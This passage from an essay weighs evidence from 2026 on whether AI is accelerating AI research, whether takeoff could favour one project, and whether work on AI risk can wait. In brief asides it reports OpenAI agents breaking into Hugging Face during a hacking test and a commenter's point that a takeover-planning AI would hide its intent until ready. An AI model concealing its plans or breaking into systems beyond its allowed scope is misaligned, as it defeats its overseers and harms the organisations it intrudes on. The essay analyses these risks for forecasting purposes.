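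This was faster than many had expected. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Zvi Mowshowitz mentions a forecast by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz adds that the acceleration is clear only if one counts Anthropic's unreleased models.

Anthropic's policy counts progress as "dramatic acceleration" if it is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. The company said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. She works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.

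Cotra also says that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Suppose the pace of research took one year to double, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The next would take six months and the one after that three months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into the following year. This assumes that the feedback is above the threshold. One doubling can't show that it is, because a useful new tool could raise the pace once without causing further acceleration.

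Staff estimates of their own productivity provide another rough check. The Indian Express reports that people using Anthropic's best internal model felt about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If the doubling took three or four months, and Anthropic's models were gaining 29 points a year on its own index, productivity doubled over about seven to ten points. That is 7 to 10 percent per point, again below 15 percent. Anthropic's index isn't identical to Epoch's, and people are poor judges of their own productivity, so the result is only suggestive.

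Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR warned that much of the evidence it had seen could be interpreted in several ways.

OpenAI's figures also show rapid but uneven change. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, estimates that the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. People remained central to the work, and the agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing software to run finished models.

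Experts still disagree about whether AI will lead to explosive growth. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, in which academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Company staff know more about unreleased systems, but they also have more to gain if others expect a lot from those systems.

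### Would faster research favour one project?

The GovAI paper, whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, warns that an intelligence explosion could compress years of AI progress into months or less. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, and automation could add the equivalent of millions more. It also warns that a modest lead could become decisive. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report citing Axios, says the paper accepts that limited hardware, tasks that are hard to automate and diminishing returns could slow or prevent the explosion.

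Kokotajlo's revised argument is that faster progress shortens a project's lead, measured in time, if rivals can use the same discoveries, but not if each project relies on its own.

OpenAI and Anthropic each report that AI is doing more of their research, so the feedback from AI into AI research isn't confined to one company. But Anthropic told METR that it had redacted information that could speed up other developers. If the most useful discoveries increasingly stay inside the companies that make them, the gap between companies could widen even as they all accelerate. The evidence from 2026 therefore raises the chance of a fast takeoff more clearly than the chance of a local one.

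### Would faster research change the world quickly?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. It estimates that the computing power available to run AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold. Together, these trends would allow the number of AI researchers to grow about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows about 4 percent a year.

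While AI does little of the research, its growth hardly affects the total effort. Suppose AI eventually does as much research as people, one unit each. A year later, people would do 1.04 units and AI 25, so the total would rise from 2 to about 26, or 13-fold. Discoveries would rise by less than that, because ideas get harder to find and many experiments take time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect less acceleration in drug development and particle physics, for example, than in mathematics.

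Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects on the world to take decades. They separate progress in AI methods from developing products and from people adopting them. AlphaZero could learn a game in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because mistakes on real roads are dangerous. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but people used it in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. They also expect automation to play a gradually larger part in AI research, with no single moment when self-improvement begins.

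The historical argument against a sudden takeoff is strongest where a project needs customers, factories or permission to experiment on people. A company with much better software would still need time to get these, and its rivals could use that time to catch up. This is a serious problem for any foom scenario that lasts only days.

The historical record is a weaker guide to actions that a program can take directly, without waiting for an industry to adopt it. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face the month before, while taking a test of their hacking skills. Narayanan and Kapoor think most risks come from deployment rather than development, but this break-in happened during a test.

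### How much evidence would it take?

Suppose someone starts with a 1 percent chance of a sudden, broad takeoff within one project, which is odds of 1 to 99. They then find evidence that is 20 times as likely if such a takeoff is coming as if it isn't. The odds become 20 to 99, and the probability is

*20 / (20 + 99) ≈ 17 percent*

Even with strong evidence, the takeoff remains unlikely, but its probability of 17 percent is far too high to ignore. A probability of 50 percent would require evidence 99 times as likely to appear if the takeoff is coming as if it is not.

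| Starting estimate | After evidence 5 times as likely | 20 times as likely | 100 times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 9% |
| 1% | 5% | 17% | 50% |
| 2.5% | 11% | 34% | 72% |

A factor of 20 is hard to justify. METR's finding, for example, may justify only a factor of two. Suppose, using invented percentages, that there is a 90 percent chance of seeing AI speed up research beforehand if a single-project takeoff is coming, and a 45 percent chance of seeing it otherwise. The second chance is high because a fast takeoff shared by several companies would produce the same sign. The finding would then raise the probability of a single-project takeoff from 1 percent to about 2 percent. It is much better evidence against the view that AI research will continue at its old pace.

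Multiplying the arguments together works only if they are independent. Three independent pieces of evidence, each three times as likely if a takeoff is coming as if one isn't, would multiply the odds of a takeoff by 27. But the arguments from apes and from brain size rely on much of the same evidence, so counting both in full would overstate its weight.

Doubt about the second premise can matter more than any of this. Suppose someone is 80 percent confident that history is a good guide and gives a 1 percent chance in that case. If history is a poor guide, they would say 20 percent. Their overall estimate is

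*0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20% = 4.8 percent*

Most of that comes from the possibility that AI doesn't belong in the reference class. To keep the estimate near 1 percent, one has to be very confident that it does.

### Does rarity mean that work on AI risk can wait?

Hanson thinks early work on controlling AI is poorly timed. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, he imagines a taxi firm whose scheduling AI stops sending cars to passengers. The firm would quickly notice and replace the AI. For larger failures, he relies on existing safeguards such as liability insurance.

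He adds that people usually learn to control a system by studying it in detail, which they can't do before it exists. Money invested now would also pay for more research later. He doesn't object to small groups working on unlikely scenarios, as long as their budgets are in proportion. But unless AI is unusually lumpy, he sees no reason to think early control work is especially valuable.

A problem with an AI system may not show up in a firm's results. In the discussion of *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, one commenter argued that businesses track their revenue closely and would soon notice unhappy customers. Another replied that an AI planning a takeover would have no reason to lose its owner money before it was ready. Competition also protects people less if many firms use AI systems with the same hidden flaw.

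Even a widely shared takeoff can be too fast for the usual remedies. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as quickly. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. They argue that some protections, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only before anyone has a large advantage.

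Several of the dangers don't require one project to overtake the world. The GovAI paper warns of AI-enabled pandemics, attacks on essential infrastructure and research that people can no longer oversee. Cunningham and colleagues add that companies with slightly different technical skills could end up with very different amounts of power.

Hanson's argument for waiting was stronger when he made it. He said that people had only vague ideas of what much more important AI systems would look like, and that no existing system seemed inclined to mount a coup. Researchers can now study systems that carry out research and have broken into other organisations' computers, which provide the concrete details he wanted people to wait for. His argument for investing money now and spending it on research later also depends on how much time is left. At 5 percent interest, a research budget grows by 63 percent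 in ten years but by only 10 percent in two.

Narayanan and Kapoor share his expectation of gradual change but don't conclude that people should wait. They want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI and make society more resilient to accidents and attacks, whatever their cause. They oppose drastic restrictions, which they think would concentrate power and leave society more fragile if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. The GovAI paper favours stronger measures, including a possible speed limit on AI progress, but it also puts better information first. It calls for auditors inside the leading companies and regular reports on how much research AI does and how fast its abilities are growing.
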